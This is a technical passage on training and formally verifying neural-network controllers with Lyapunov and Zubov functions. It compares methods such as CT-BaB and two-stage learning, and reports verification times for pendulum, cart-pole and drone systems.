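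If a verifier runs out of time, that is only weak evidence that the region is invalid. Shi and colleagues ran the verifier on their own networks for the drone with lidar, and after 12 hours it had given no answer. When they started it from boxes already split during training, it proved the same region in 0.8 hours. The proof required checking 2.7 billion boxes, almost a million per second.

### Finding the largest provable threshold

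A condition that holds for one ρ also holds for every smaller one, because lowering ρ only makes V(x) ≥ ρ easier to satisfy. The largest valid threshold can therefore be found by bisection. Yang and colleagues start from the estimate that training provides:

1. Run the verifier with this ρ. If it succeeds, multiply ρ by a fixed factor until it fails. If it fails, divide ρ by the factor until it succeeds.
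2. Test the midpoint between the highest proved value and the lowest failed one, and replace one of the two with it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Yang and colleagues' code page shows a run for the pendulum that starts at 603.52 and ends with a proof at 708.06 and a failure at 708.13. These values fit a search that doubles the first guess once and then halves the gap 13 times, which would take 15 verifier runs in all.

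The procedure counts a run that exceeds its time limit, 100 seconds in this example, as a failure. The proof at 708.06 is still valid, but the failure at 708.13 does not necessarily mean that a counterexample exists, so more time could raise the threshold. A timeout at an early midpoint could lower the threshold much more than a late one, because the bisection never returns to values above that midpoint.

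For slow models, the code has an option to search only for counterexamples during bisection. The resulting ρ must then pass a full run of the verifier before the region is certified.

### Why states near the target are hardest

F is always zero at the target, because the closed loop stays there and V is zero, which makes V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) zero. Any error in the bounds therefore makes the upper bound on F positive on a box that contains the target. dReal has the same problem.

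Boxes near the target are also hard to verify. With a quadratic V and smooth dynamics, F at a small distance r from the target is roughly −cr² for some positive c, while the error of the bounds on a box with side s is roughly proportional to s². The proof therefore needs boxes whose sides are at most a fixed fraction of their distance from the target. The ring between r and r/2 takes about as many boxes as the ring between r/2 and r/4, and so on, so reaching the target would take infinitely many boxes. If the verifier stops at a thousandth of the original distance, it has to cover only about ten rings.

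Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule so that the verifier tends to cut boxes at the target. Their code also leaves out a small box around the target, by default 0.1 per cent of the full size, because the verifier may have numerical problems where V is close to zero. Removing a box from the middle of a larger one leaves two pieces per variable, so the sample output for the pendulum with only its angle measured, which has four variables, lists eight pieces. The verifier proved all eight, taking 12 seconds per piece on average and 23 at most.

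The paper's convergence theorem requires the condition to hold at every state in B, so it does not apply directly to a check that leaves out a hole around the target. Like the earlier methods that left out such a neighbourhood, this check proves only that every trajectory from the region reaches the hole. In discrete time, the state could in principle jump from the hole to anywhere else.

An additional check can rule this out. For every x in the hole, the verifier would have to prove that x⁺ stays in B and that V(x⁺) ≤ c, for some c well below ρ. This is much easier than proving a decrease, because the two sides of the inequality no longer approach zero together. Once the state entered the hole, V could never again exceed the larger of c and its maximum in the hole, so the state would stay near the target. Control theorists call this *practical stability*. Ledesma Martin and Pauli likewise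 note that their own check can support practical stability under further conditions but does not prove convergence to the target.

In their 2025 paper on Zubov sampling, Li and colleagues replaced the box-shaped hole for continuous-time systems with the small set where V ≤ c₁. They choose a second threshold, c₂ > c₁, and prove that V decreases wherever its value lies between the two. A trajectory that reaches the small set therefore stays there, although it may keep moving inside it.

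The tutorial uses a small tolerance instead of a hole in its discrete-time example. The verifier proves

V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.000001

at every state, including those next to the target. Repeating this inequality shows that V eventually falls to 0.00001 or as close to it as we like, since 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. If V = x², the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target. This is practical stability again, with an explicit limit on the remaining distance and no unchecked states.

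### Closing the gap with a local proof

To prove convergence to the target itself, researchers rewrite the condition so that it no longer approaches zero there. *LyZNet* (2024), a software tool for continuous-time systems, starts from the local argument described earlier, with a quadratic function xᵀPx for the linear part of ẋ = Ax + g(x). The remainder g is small enough if

2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖²

for a known positive number r. Both sides are zero at the target, so dReal returns a false counterexample close to it.

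Dividing by ‖x‖² before calling the solver fixes this problem. By the mean value theorem, ‖g(x)‖ is at most ‖x‖ times the largest norm of the derivative Dg between the target and x, so it is enough to prove that 2‖P‖‖Dg(x)‖ ≤ r. At the target, Dg is zero and r is positive, so the inequality is strict there. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses the same theorem and presents it as a way to avoid excluding a neighbourhood of the target.

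Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, builds the local proof into V, a known local Lyapunov function multiplied by the exponential of a network's output. The network's output is zero at the target, so V behaves like the known function nearby and is guaranteed to decrease in some ball around the target, whatever the weights are. A separate calculation gives a safe radius for this ball, and a verifier checks the rest of the region. The method also works for some systems whose linear part alone does not determine their stability. However, it doesn't train a controller, and the systems in the examples are already stable.

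### How long the proofs take

The table lists the times that Yang and colleagues report for verifying their own networks.

| System | State variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Path following | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |

Training took between 7 and 13 minutes on all five systems, so verification took most of the total time for the drones. For the drone with lidar, verification took about 70 times as long as training. The verification times appear to be for a single threshold, because the eight pieces in the sample output for the angle-only pendulum add up to 96 seconds. A bisection with 15 runs of 8.9 hours each would take five and a half days, which explains why the code offers a shortcut for slow models.

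Yang and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on networks from Wu and colleagues' 2023 method and compared its verification times with those of the original mixed-integer verifier.

| System | State variables | Mixed-integer verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path following | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar drone (PVTOL) | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

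On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up. It was 3.5 times faster on the pole on a cart and almost nine times faster on PVTOL. For PVTOL, Yang and colleagues kept the flawed region from the 2023 code to give both programs the same task. The last row therefore compares only speed, and neither run produced a valid stability proof.

α,β-CROWN needs only a backward pass for each box, where the mixed-integer solver needs a linear program for each subproblem, and it can process many boxes in parallel. It also bounds the sine or a product in the same pass as the network, so the dynamics need no separate enclosure.

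Liu compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on two continuous-time systems with two variables each. α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on the first system, compared with 1,045 for dReal, and 53 seconds on the second, compared with 346. The hardware also differed, with α,β-CROWN running on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and dReal running as 48 parallel jobs.

Liu reports no proof for a third system, which has ten variables, and describes such problems as still challenging for both verifiers. Liu instead tested 2²⁰ (about a million) random states, as many as there are points in a ten-dimensional grid with only four points along each side. Roughly half of the tested states lay in the learned region, and V decreased at every one of these.

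## Training on proven bounds instead of single counterexamples

Verification of the drone controllers took hours partly because training had done nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. This is Shi and colleagues' main criticism of counterexample-guided training. Gradient descent on counterexamples reduces the violation to zero at single states, but a verifier needs an upper bound on the violation that is zero or less over a whole box of states. Shi and colleagues train on that upper bound, using a method they call CT-BaB ("certified training with branch-and-bound"). They published the final version of their paper in June 2026, and its results replace those of a 2024 preprint.

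### A correct network that is hard to prove

For the three-neuron controller from the previous section, the violation never exceeds −0.2 on the box from 0.5 to 3.5, but the best linear bound over the whole box was 0.1. Training on counterexamples would not change this network, because the box contains no counterexamples.

Training on the bound would change it. Let w be the weight of the second neuron, which was 1.2. Repeating the calculation with w left open gives an upper bound of

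1.25w − 1.4.

Gradient descent on this bound lowers w. At w = 1.1 the bound is −0.025, so the verifier can prove the condition over the whole box without splitting it.

Training on proven bounds is called *certified training*. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, where each bound covers a small neighbourhood of one training image. A controller has to meet its condition throughout the region of interest, and a single bound over the whole region would be far too loose to be useful. CT-BaB therefore divides the region into many small boxes and uses them as training data.

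### How CT-BaB trains

The condition to be proved is the one from Yang and colleagues: at every state in the region of interest, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and the next state stays inside. Training starts from random weights and runs as follows:

1. Cut the region of interest into a grid of boxes, roughly as many as fit into one training batch of 30,000.
2. For each box b, compute a guaranteed upper bound U(b) on the violation by bound propagation. Also run ten steps of projected gradient ascent (PGD) inside the box, and let A(b) be the violation at the state it finds.
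3. Adjust the weights of the controller and V by gradient descent on the loss below.
4. After each pass through the data, replace every box whose bound is still positive by its two halves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 15,000 training steps, then give the networks to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

The loss is

L = average over all boxes of [ max(0, U(b) + ε) + λ max(0, A(b) + ε) ] + L_region,

where ε and λ are both 0.0001. The margin ε asks for slightly more than the condition requires.

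Shi and colleagues keep the PGD term because it removes most counterexamples quickly, so the bound term can mainly serve to make the network provable. The PGD term also helps with boxes whose bounds are still positive when training ends, since the verifier can prove them later only if they contain no counterexamples. But A(b) can never exceed U(b), so with λ = 0.0001 the PGD term is at most a ten-thousandth of the bound term. Its gradient could still affect training, but they report no run without the PGD term.

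### Choosing where to cut

To split a box, CT-BaB tries halving it along each dimension, adds up the loss of the two halves, and keeps the split with the lowest total. With six state variables, this means bounding 12 half-boxes per split. The extra work is modest because most boxes soon pass and need no more splitting.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), the preprint of this work, compared this rule with two simpler ones on the planar drone. One used a grid of 65 million boxes and never split them. The other always halved a box along its longest side. The verifier could not fully certify either resulting network, and their candidate regions had volumes of 0.08 and 0.0095, compared with 54.39 for the full method.

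With the fixed grid, 99.95 per cent of the boxes passed, compared with 88 per cent for the full method. But nearly all of the fixed grid's boxes passed only because they lay outside the region, where the condition holds automatically. Among boxes that might overlap the region, only 38 per cent passed with the fixed grid, compared with 87 per cent for the full method. A high share of proved boxes is therefore weak evidence that a proof is nearly complete.

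The preprint also shows that the small boxes left by repeated cuts cluster where at least one state variable is near its target value. V tends to be small there, so the bounds have little room for error.

### Keeping the region from collapsing

The term L_region stops training from shrinking the region to almost nothing. CT-BaB draws random states from the region of interest, and if the share with V(x) < ρ is below a target, it adds a penalty proportional to the average of

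max(0, V(x) − ρ + ε).

(The published formula has +ρ − ε instead, which would penalise nearly every state. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper's text describes the version given here.) The threshold ρ stays fixed at 1 throughout training, so only changes in V make the region grow or shrink.

The target share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues adjust for each system, and they make it as large as training allows. It is between 60 and 90 per cent for the pendulum and path following, and 10 per cent for the other systems. Neither of the final drone regions comes close to 10 per cent. An ellipsoid inside a box with six or more dimensions always fills less than 10 per cent of the box, so reaching the target would require ellipsoids that extend beyond it.

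### Reusing the boxes in the final proof

By the end of training, CT-BaB has divided the region of interest into boxes, with smaller boxes around the difficult states. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, would normally discard this division and start again from the whole region. Shi and colleagues modified the verifier to load the training boxes instead. This does not weaken the proof, provided that the boxes still cover the whole region and the verifier computes its own bounds on each of them.

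| System | Training time | Boxes at end of training | Proved by then | Proof from scratch | Proof from saved boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 1.7 min | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 11.0 min | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 12.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Path following, wide steering limit | 3.3 min | 0.6 million | 98.4% | 19.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Path following, narrow steering limit | 14.9 min | 1.3 million | 99.6% | 17.2 s | 3.6 s |
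| Pendulum, angle only | 11.8 min | 3.4 million | 99.7% | 48.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 48.7 min | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 68 s | 2.7 s |
| Planar drone, PVTOL model | 1 h | 19.0 million | 95.6% | 109 s | 16 s |
| Planar drone | 1.5 h | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 144 s | 49 s |
| Planar drone with lidar | 2.0 h | 20.4 million | 94.0% | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

The verifier completed the proof for all nine systems. The percentages cannot all be simple fractions of the box count, because one unproved box out of 68,686 would lower the first percentage to 99.9985. They may be weighted by volume.

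Proving the last few per cent can take most of the work. If the figure for the lidar drone is a count, about 1.2 million boxes remained unproved when training ended. The verifier examined 2.7 billion boxes to finish the proof, more than 2,000 for each one left over.

For the planar drone, verification fell from 1.1 hours with the networks of Yang and colleagues to 49 seconds. Most of this gain came from the networks themselves, because a proof from scratch took only 144 seconds. (In their tutorial, Li and colleagues still describe the CT-BaB network as five times faster to verify. This matches the preprint, where the proof took 11.5 minutes.)

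On the lidar drone, the proof took 0.8 hours with the saved boxes; without them, it hit the 12-hour timeout mentioned earlier. The proof for the older network, which has a far smaller region, took 8.9 hours. Total time is a fairer measure because some of the work of the proof has moved into training. For the lidar drone, the total fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. For the planar drone without lidar, it rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51, because training took 1.5 hours instead of eight minutes.

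### Region sizes in proportion

The next table compares the certified regions. The older region for the pole on a cart comes from the 2023 method of Wu and colleagues. There was no valid earlier result for PVTOL. The last column gives the factor by which the region would have to grow in every direction to produce its gain in volume.

| System | State variables | Older region | CT-BaB region | Older share of box | New share of box | Gain in volume | Gain in width |
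|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 41% | 88% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 33% | 79% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Path following, wide limit | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 51% | 58% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Path following, narrow limit | 2 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 29% | 39% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 27% | 52% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 0.2% | 8.4% | 36 | 2.5 |
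| Planar drone, PVTOL model | 6 | none | 47 | none | 0.9% | – | – |
| Planar drone | 6 | 3.3 | 54.4 | 0.12% | 2.0% | 17 | 1.6 |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 164 | 1.9 |

For the planar drone, the table uses the tilt range of ±π/2 from the original paper and the preprint. The 2026 version prints ±π, which would halve both shares, but its region is exactly the same size as in the preprint. For PVTOL, the 2026 version also prints ±π, and the table uses that range.

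The 164-fold gain in volume for the lidar drone is equivalent to making the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each of its eight dimensions. The full box has a volume of only 0.001, and the new region fills about a thousandth of it. The gain still matters in practice, because the older region has the volume of a box with sides 23 per cent as long as the full box's, while the new region has the volume of one with sides 43 per cent as long.

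### Counting grid points in eight dimensions

Shi and colleagues estimate these sizes by laying a grid over the region of interest, which is a box, and multiplying the box's volume by the fraction of grid points inside the certified region. This works well with two variables but can be very inaccurate with eight.

Suppose the region is a ball around the target, in an eight-dimensional box with each coordinate running from −1 to 1. A grid with ten points along each side, at ±0.1, ±0.3 and so on up to ±0.9, has 100 million points. The points nearest the target have all eight coordinates at ±0.1 and lie 0.28 away from it. The next nearest have one coordinate at ±0.3 and lie 0.4 away. A ball of any radius between 0.28 and 0.4 therefore contains 256 grid points. Just above 0.4, the count jumps to 2,304, and the volume estimate goes from a quarter of the true value to more than twice it.

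A ball with the same share of the box as the older lidar region has a radius of 0.38, so an estimate from this grid would be 38 per cent of its true size. A finer grid would do better, and a tilted ellipsoid would not produce such sharp jumps, but Shi and colleagues do not give their grid spacing. Sampling random states avoids the jumps, but only about seven in a million would fall in the older region, so an estimate from a million states would have a standard error of nearly 40 per cent. The factor of 164 is a ratio of two such estimates, so it could be far from the true ratio.

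For both drones in the comparison, a better method is available. V is quadratic there, V(x) = xᵀPx, so the set where V(x) < ρ is an ellipsoid with volume

c ρ^(d/2) / √(det P),

where d is the number of variables and c is π³/6 for six variables and π⁴/24 for eight. This is exact if the ellipsoid lies inside the box. If the box cuts off part of it, one can draw random states from the ellipsoid and count how many lie in the box. That takes few samples unless the box removes almost everything.

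### What the proofs cover near the target

As with the earlier networks, a complete proof needs a hole or a tolerance at the target, but Shi and colleagues describe neither. Their box counts suggest a hole, since training began with 58,080 boxes for the pendulum and 40,400 for path following, each one fewer than a full grid (241 by 241 and 201 by 201). If the proof also omits the cell at the target, it shows that trajectories reach this cell but not that they converge to the target.

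The proof for the planar drone may have a second gap, because Shi and colleagues set κ = 0 in the preprint, as Yang and colleagues had done. The condition then requires only that V never rises, which does not prove convergence. V almost certainly falls, because boxes normally pass the check with some margin. The verifier could confirm this by recording the largest upper bound on the change in V that it accepted in any box. If that bound is below zero, V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the state reaches the hole.

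### Provable, and provable quickly

Yang and colleagues claim that counterexamples found with little compute, combined with suitable regularisation, are enough to guide training, and the verifier did prove all their networks correct. The CT-BaB results are consistent with this, but they show that a provably correct network can still take hours to verify.

A designer can certify only a region that the verifier can finish checking in the time available, so networks that are slow to verify end up with small certified regions. Shi and colleagues argue that this happened with the earlier drone controllers.

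It is less clear whether training on bounds can produce proofs that gradient search cannot produce at all. CT-BaB succeeded on PVTOL, where the corrected 2023 method had failed. But that method used a mixed-integer solver and required V to decrease throughout the box, so its failure is little evidence about gradient search under the newer condition. The pole on a cart is better evidence, because the 2024 method failed on it in every run by Li, Zhong and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues report one result per system and no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably CT-BaB does better.

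Besides the bounds, CT-BaB has a different loss, a different region term and random starting weights, and it trained about 11 times as long on the planar drone and 16 times as long on the lidar drone. The new region term or the longer training may account for some of the increase in region size. One could isolate the effect of the bounds by training on the PGD term alone, with a larger weight, and keeping everything else the same, but the preprint's ablation varies only the splitting.

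*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses adversarial rather than certified training and leaves the proof to α,β-CROWN afterward. Li and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with bounds as the main objective and counterexamples as an additional safeguard. The search for counterexamples becomes more effective as the boxes get smaller, as it does in the verifier.

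### When a loss of zero is the proof

CT-BaB leaves up to 6 per cent of the boxes to a separate verifier. Two other methods from 2026 continue training until the bounds pass everywhere, so the proof is complete when training ends.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems with random noise. It requires the state to reach a goal before entering an unsafe set, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The function V has to be non-negative, at most 1 at the starting states and at least 20 in the unsafe set, and it has to fall on average until the state reaches the goal. The chance of entering the unsafe set first is then at most 1 in 20. As in CT-BaB, the loss adds up the proven bounds on the violation in each box. The method splits only the worst boxes and merges neighbouring boxes that meet the conditions by a comfortable margin.

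The running time still grows steeply with the number of variables. For a family of test systems without a trained controller, going from two variables to five increased the number of boxes from 607 to 342,208 and the running time from 14 seconds to 32 hours. When the method also trained a controller, the largest system was a tilt-rotor aircraft with three variables, which took 23 hours. These runs used a CPU rather than a GPU, so the times are not directly comparable with those of CT-BaB.

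Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train on bounds for ten state variables, but they prove a different property, contraction. A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. Contraction is useful for a drone that has to follow a moving reference, because the reference is also a trajectory.

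With one variable and motion ẋ = f(x), a small gap δ between two trajectories changes at the rate f′(x)δ. The gap shrinks at a rate of at least c if f′(x) ≤ −c. With more variables, f′ becomes the matrix J of partial derivatives, and the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow for a while before it shrinks. A second network therefore learns a matrix Θ(x) that changes how distance is measured from place to place. In its simplest form, the condition is that the matrix

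G = Θᵀ( Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI) )

satisfies vᵀGv ≤ 0 for every vector v, where Θ̇ is the rate of change of Θ along the motion and I is the identity matrix.

The way this condition is written affects its bounds. In one dimension, let Θ lie between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the factored form of 2G above gives an upper limit of 0, which is just enough for a proof. Multiplying out the brackets gives the equivalent expression 2ΘΘ̇ + 2Θ²J + 2cΘ², but its upper limit is 1.5 because it repeats Θ more often, which loosens the bounds.

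Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 100 entries of G over a box of states. Checking every combination of these limits would require testing 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, more than 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem by Jiří Rohn to reduce this to one matrix for each choice of ten signs, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If all 1,024 pass, the condition holds throughout the box.

They tested the method on a drone in three dimensions, with positions up to 10 metres from the centre and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Training began with a region one hundredth of the final size in each direction and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and needed only 100 boxes, all cut along the two tilt angles. Such coarse boxes can work partly because the contraction condition need not approach zero at a target, so the proof doesn't have to leave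 out a region around the target or use tiny boxes around that region.

However, the certified region is not a region of attraction. Contraction holds inside the box, but the proof does not show that trajectories stay there, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning. The controller's output also has no limit. Harapanahalli and colleagues name both as problems for future work.

For tracking, Harapanahalli and colleagues do give a condition under which the state provably stays in the box and converges to the reference. Its simplest form requires the starting state to be within R/√50 of the reference, where R is the radius of a ball around the reference that always stays inside the box. The tilt limit of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians, restricts R to 0.39 even for a drone hovering at the centre. This simple guarantee therefore covers starting positions less than 6 centimetres from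 the reference, in a box 20 metres wide. A more exact calculation could enlarge this set, but it requires finding shortest paths under the learned measure of distance, which they describe as difficult.

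## Regions that pass the search but have not been proved

CT-BaB ended with a proof for all nine of its systems, the largest of which has eight state variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, trained controllers for systems with up to twelve. They work in continuous time, where proofs are harder, and ran three checks of increasing strength on each controller:

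1. Simulate trajectories from random states in the learned region and see whether they reach the target.
2. Run a strong PGD search for states where the conditions of the proof fail.
3. Prove with α,β-CROWN that the conditions hold at every state.

All seven test cases with two or four state variables passed the simulations and the PGD search, and α,β-CROWN proved their regions. Three systems with six variables also passed the simulations and the PGD search, but α,β-CROWN did not complete a proof for their regions. A drone with twelve variables passed only the simulations.

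### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function proves that some set lies inside the region of attraction but gives no indication of how much it leaves out. A theorem by Vladimir Zubov concerns a stricter kind of function, W, which marks the exact edge of the region. W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 towards the edge or as the state moves infinitely far away. Along the motion ẋ = f(x), it must also satisfy Zubov's equation,

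∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If W meets these conditions on a set, that set is the entire region of attraction.

Li and colleagues use a known solution,

W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt ),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the state's distance from the target, raised to the power p, over the whole trajectory. It is small for states that settle quickly and infinite for states that never settle, so W is 1 outside the region of attraction. For this W, Zubov's equation becomes

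∇W(x) · f(x) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ.

The system ẋ = −x + x³ is simple enough to solve by hand. States between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and states further out run away. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

The function W reaches 1 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1. The set where W ≤ 0.95 extends to |x| = 0.987, so a threshold slightly below 1 excludes very little of the region.

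Nobody can solve the equation by hand for a drone with a neural controller, so Li and colleagues train a network V to approximate W. Zubov's theorem is exact for W but not for V, so the set V ≤ c is only an estimate of the region. They typically set c = 0.95, but lower it to around 0.9 for systems with more variables because V may fit the equation less well in those systems.

### Estimating the region in a growing box

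The first training stage produces a controller that mostly works and a rough V. The controller has the form

u(x) = u_max tanh( N(x) − N(0) + tanh⁻¹(u\*/u_max) ),

where N is a network, u_max is the torque limit and u\* is the equilibrium input. As in Yang and colleagues' construction, the output at the target is always u\*. V is a network followed by a sigmoid function, which keeps its values between 0 and 1.

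Li and colleagues adjust V to reduce the difference between the two sides of Zubov's equation and to match the integral formula. They adjust the controller to make V fall as fast as possible along the motion. Two other loss terms push V towards zero at the target and towards 1 on the boundary of a box twice the size of the training box.

The integral formula would normally require simulating every trajectory until it settles. Li and colleagues simulate only up to a short time T and let V at the end point stand for the rest:

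W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀ᵀ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(φ(T, x)) ).

About 50 steps of a millisecond each were often enough.

Training in this stage needs a mixture of states inside and outside the current region. Training only on states outside tends to shrink the region towards the target, while nothing makes it grow if all the states lie inside. Random draws do not give a good mixture. For the pole on a cart, the final region fills less than one per cent of the box, so nearly every random state lies outside it. Li and colleagues therefore use PGD to collect the training states, moving one batch until V is below c and another towards states where V is close to 1.

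The box also changes during training. It starts small, and at regular intervals the program simulates trajectories from states with V ≤ c and discards those that do not converge. The new box is the smallest one that entirely contains the remaining trajectories, enlarged by a fixed factor. In one run for the planar drone, the box at first covered horizontal positions within 0.3 metres of the target and by the end covered positions up to 12 metres away.

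### Removing the counterexamples

The second stage is a counterexample-guided loop that searches only with PGD. Because V is not exactly zero at the target, it has small violations nearby, as in the 2019 method. Li and colleagues therefore require V to fall only between a low threshold c₁ and a high threshold c₂. The search maximises

min( V̇(x), V(x) − c₁, c₂ − V(x) ),

which is positive only if V rises at x and V(x) lies between the thresholds.

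Unlike the clipped loss in Yang and colleagues' printed algorithm, this objective generally has a slope outside the region, so trial states there can move towards the region. But the slope may be very small, because the slope of a sigmoid is proportional to V(1 − V), which is about 0.001 where V = 0.999. The printed algorithm takes plain gradient steps from random states in the box, so states far outside the region may hardly move.

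Verified-Intelligence's code page, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, gives example settings for an oscillator with two variables. Each search starts from 60,000 states and takes 300 steps, and training ends after 100 consecutive searches find no counterexample. This is a dense search in two dimensions, but in the final box of the planar drone, the region fills about 0.16 per cent of the volume, so fewer than 100 of 60,000 random starts would lie inside it.

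The loop keeps the states with the worst violations and trains V and the controller until V falls at those states. The first stage has already shaped the region, so extra loss terms keep V close to its earlier values at the target and near 1 on the boundary of the box. Li and colleagues report total training times in the conference version of the paper of 15 to 51 minutes for two variables, about two hours for the pole on a cart and about five hours for six variables. With six variables, the second stage took roughly two thirds of the time.

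### Why continuous time is harder to verify

In discrete time, the verifier compares V at two states, but in continuous time it has to bound V̇, which contains the partial derivatives of V. By the chain rule, computing these derivatives means multiplying through all the layers of the network. Each tanh neuron contributes the factor 1 − tanh² y, a bell-shaped function of the neuron's input y.

α,β-CROWN already had straight-line bounds for tanh and for squares, so it could have bounded this factor in two steps, but the errors of the two steps add up. Take a neuron whose input y lies between 0 and 2. The true factor lies between 0.07 and 1. If the verifier bounds tanh by its tangent in the middle of the range and then bounds the square, the lower limit is −0.14. The verifier then has to allow for a neuron whose output falls when its input rises, which a tanh neuron never does. Li and colleagues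 instead draw a line directly under the bell-shaped curve. With their rule for placing it, the lower limit is 0.03.

Even with better lines, the verifier adds error to its bounds each time it multiplies a slope of V by a velocity, because it has only a range for each. A drone with six variables has six such products, in addition to those inside the network and in the equations of motion. Li and colleagues attribute the limits of their proofs to these loose bounds.

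### Moving the thresholds during the proof

The verifier has to show that V decreases wherever it is between c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory leaves the box from a state with V ≤ c₂. Every trajectory from such a state then ends up in the small set V ≤ c₁. Finding the best thresholds by bisection would take many complete runs. One run took 21 hours for the pole on a cart, so 15 runs would take 13 days.

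Li and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN so that it adjusts both thresholds in a single run:

1. Compute bounds for a batch of boxes, and pick the unproved box with the highest upper bound on V̇.
2. Search this box for a counterexample.
3. If the search finds one, move the nearer threshold just past its value of V, so that the band excludes it.
4. Split the unproved boxes and continue until none are left or the thresholds meet.

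As with lowering ρ, moving a threshold inwards leaves every box that has already passed proved.

How useful the result is depends on where the thresholds end up. Suppose the band starts as 0.01 to 0.99. A counterexample with V = 0.985 lowers c₂ slightly and trims the edge of the region. A counterexample with V = 0.4 is nearer to the low threshold, so it raises c₁ to 0.4, and the proof no longer shows that V falls below 0.4. In both published examples for the proved systems, c₁ is at most 0.022, c₂ is at least 0.95, and the set where V is below c₁ fills less than 0.1 per cent of the region, so neither is close to this second case.

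(One formula in the conference version exempts every state with V below c₂ instead of c₁, which would leave almost nothing to check. This is presumably a misprint, because the theorem and the algorithm both use the correct band.)

The counterexamples in step 3 are also evidence about PGD. Li and colleagues write that small violations can remain near the two thresholds after training. A region that never goes through branch and bound does not get this second search, which uses smaller boxes.

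### Which controllers pass which check

Li and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and applied all three checks to the results. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed. All versions keep the growing box.

| System | Training | Simulation | PGD | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pole on a cart | Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
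| Pole on a cart | Both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pole on a cart | Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planar drone | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar drone | Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar drone | Both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar drone | Full method | 100% | 100% | not completed |

In simulation, both the first-stage controllers and the finished ones bring the state to the target in every run, but PGD finds violations in every first-stage V. Simulation alone would therefore have given no reason to run the second stage.

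On the pole and cart, no version passed PGD and then failed the proof. This is encouraging for gradient search with four variables, but the agreement is partly due to how the verifier works. If PGD missed a violation close to a threshold, the verifier could exclude it and still report success for a slightly smaller region. The other versions add little information, because they failed PGD every time.

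The second stage does not work by itself because, without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Yang and colleagues also emphasize a suitable start.

Simulation can also reveal that a proof established the wrong conditions. In the conference version, Li and colleagues report that Fossil 2.0, a tool from Abate's group, occasionally returned a controller and a Lyapunov function as valid when the controller could not stabilise any trajectory. They attribute this to a missing condition at the boundary of the domain. They therefore simulated every controller that Fossil returned and counted the run as a failure if the controller did not work.

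### Where the proofs ran out

Li and colleagues also gave their trained functions to dReal, the logic solver used in the 2019 method. The table lists example times. The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system that oscillates when nothing controls it, and the double integrator is a mass pushed along a line.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
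| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
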